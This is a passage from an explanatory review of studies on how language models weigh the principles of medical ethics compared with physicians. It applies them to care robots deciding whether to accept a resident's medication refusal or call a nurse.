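Later studies tested newer models on more cases. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave five physicians and three models 44 yes-or-no cases about autonomy, including seven about refusing treatment. The models at first agreed with the physicians' majority on 22 to 27 cases, little better than chance. After the researchers improved the prompts, agreement rose to between 38 and 40 cases. However, they report no tests on new cases, so the improved prompts may be partly tailored to these 44.

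Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, compared 12 models with 25 physicians on 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable. They labelled whether each option promoted, violated or left alone each of the four principles. They then looked for the weights that best explained each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the principles of (weight × difference between the options)

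The log-odds measures how likely the choice is. The formula is again a weighted sum, but here it describes choices a model has already made. Eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A robot running on one of those four might well pressure a resident whom most of these doctors would leave alone.

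These weights are rough. When other physicians relabelled the options, the most important principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The models' decisions were steadier. Rewording the morally relevant sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions in three of the models, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again with the same wording. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23% of decisions.

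Models also disagree. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models about 60 dilemmas, three times each. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average. The small Llama-3-8B approved the proposed action in 17% of its answers, while the others approved it in 39% to 44%. The study had no reference answers, so it doesn't show which model was right.

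### Telling a model which principles to follow

A designer can write the principles into a model's instructions instead of setting weights. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedConstBench*, using ten openly available models and 400 clinical dilemmas. They compared plain instructions with three ethical policies: the American Medical Association's principles, guidance from the World Health Organization, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". Other models then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles.

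On the published scores, the safety prompt raised non-maleficence in only five of the ten models and lowered autonomy in eight. The WHO guidance gave the best overall score for eight models but sharply lowered Llama-3-8B's, from 1.57 to 1.25. A care home therefore has to test a policy with the model its robot uses, because even a sensible policy may not make the robot behave well.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing a policy for each model in two stages. They first reject any policy that lowers a principle's score by more than 0.1 compared with plain instructions. From the rest, they take the policy that scores best on whichever principle matters most to the user. Changing the 0.1 limit can change which policy is chosen. If non-maleficence has priority, the model GLM-4-32B gets the safety prompt, which lowers its autonomy score by 0.07. With a limit of 0.05, it would get the American Medical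 Association's principles instead.

Studies disagree on which principle models handle worst. In *PrinciplismQA* (2025), most models did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, often putting the patient's choice or fairness above the best medical outcome. Yang and colleagues found the highest scores for beneficence and the lowest for justice, probably in part because they award points for beneficence when an answer contains concrete, well-supported advice, which chatbots readily give.

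All these studies used written cases that already contained the relevant facts, and none put a model in a care robot. The Pepper prototype does run on a language model, but its trials didn't test how the model weighs the principles.

### When the robot should fetch a person

Every design so far leaves some refusals to a nurse, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which ones. Townsend and colleagues base the choice on the type of drug and the number of refusals, but give no figures for the delay or staff time involved.

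In the earlier example, a dementia unit has 100 refusals, 80 confused and 20 considered, and the robot classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If each call takes a nurse ten minutes and the robot reports the 74 refusals it judges to be confused, the nurses spend 12 hours and 20 minutes on them. The robot leaves the other 26 residents alone, and eight of them don't understand what they are refusing.

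The robot could report those 26 as well. That would take another 4 hours and 20 minutes, or about 33 minutes for each confused resident it finds, and it would also report 18 people who had thought their decision through. This may be worth it for a heart drug, but it clearly isn't for a vitamin.

A designer could state the rule like this:

call a nurse if chance of confusion × harm of a mistaken refusal > cost of the call

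A call takes up the nurse's time and intrudes on the resident. Among the 26, the chance of confusion is 8 in 26, or 31%. If a mistaken refusal is five times as bad as an unnecessary call, the robot should call whenever that chance is above 20%, so it reports them. If a mistaken refusal is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and the robot leaves them alone. The five or the two is effectively a weight, and the home has to calibrate it for each kind of drug.

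If a resident refuses a tablet, a rule that the robot must call a nurse within a minute doesn't settle what it should do until she arrives. She may be busy lifting another resident, and while the robot waits, it has in effect accepted the refusal. It could leave the tablet within reach, but a confused resident might then take it on top of a later dose. Hospital ethics committees are slower still. Meier notes that their work is labour-intensive and sometimes involves long waits, so a committee could approve the home's general rules but couldn't decide in time what to do about an eight o'clock tablet.

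The evidence so far suggests that language models are poor at recognising hard cases and handing them over. Chandak and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and found that its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others. When the researchers stopped telling the models to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option. A robot that called a nurse only when its model gave inconsistent answers or declined to choose would miss many of the cases on which doctors disagree.

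Asking a model how confident it is doesn't look much better. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest confidence, with a median of 0.95, yet changed its answer between runs in six of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest, with a median of 0.75, and never changed an answer. A cut-off of 0.8 would send most of Claude's cases to a nurse and few of Gemini's. Disagreement between several models might be a better signal, but Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether combining models leads to better recommendations.

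The resident may also object to the call. Calinescu and colleagues think a care robot should normally ask for the user's consent before it calls a human operator. A woman who is sure she has taken her blood thinner will see no reason to agree. The home could settle this with her in advance, as Hooker and Kim suggest. When she moves in, she and the home could agree on which drugs the robot will always report.
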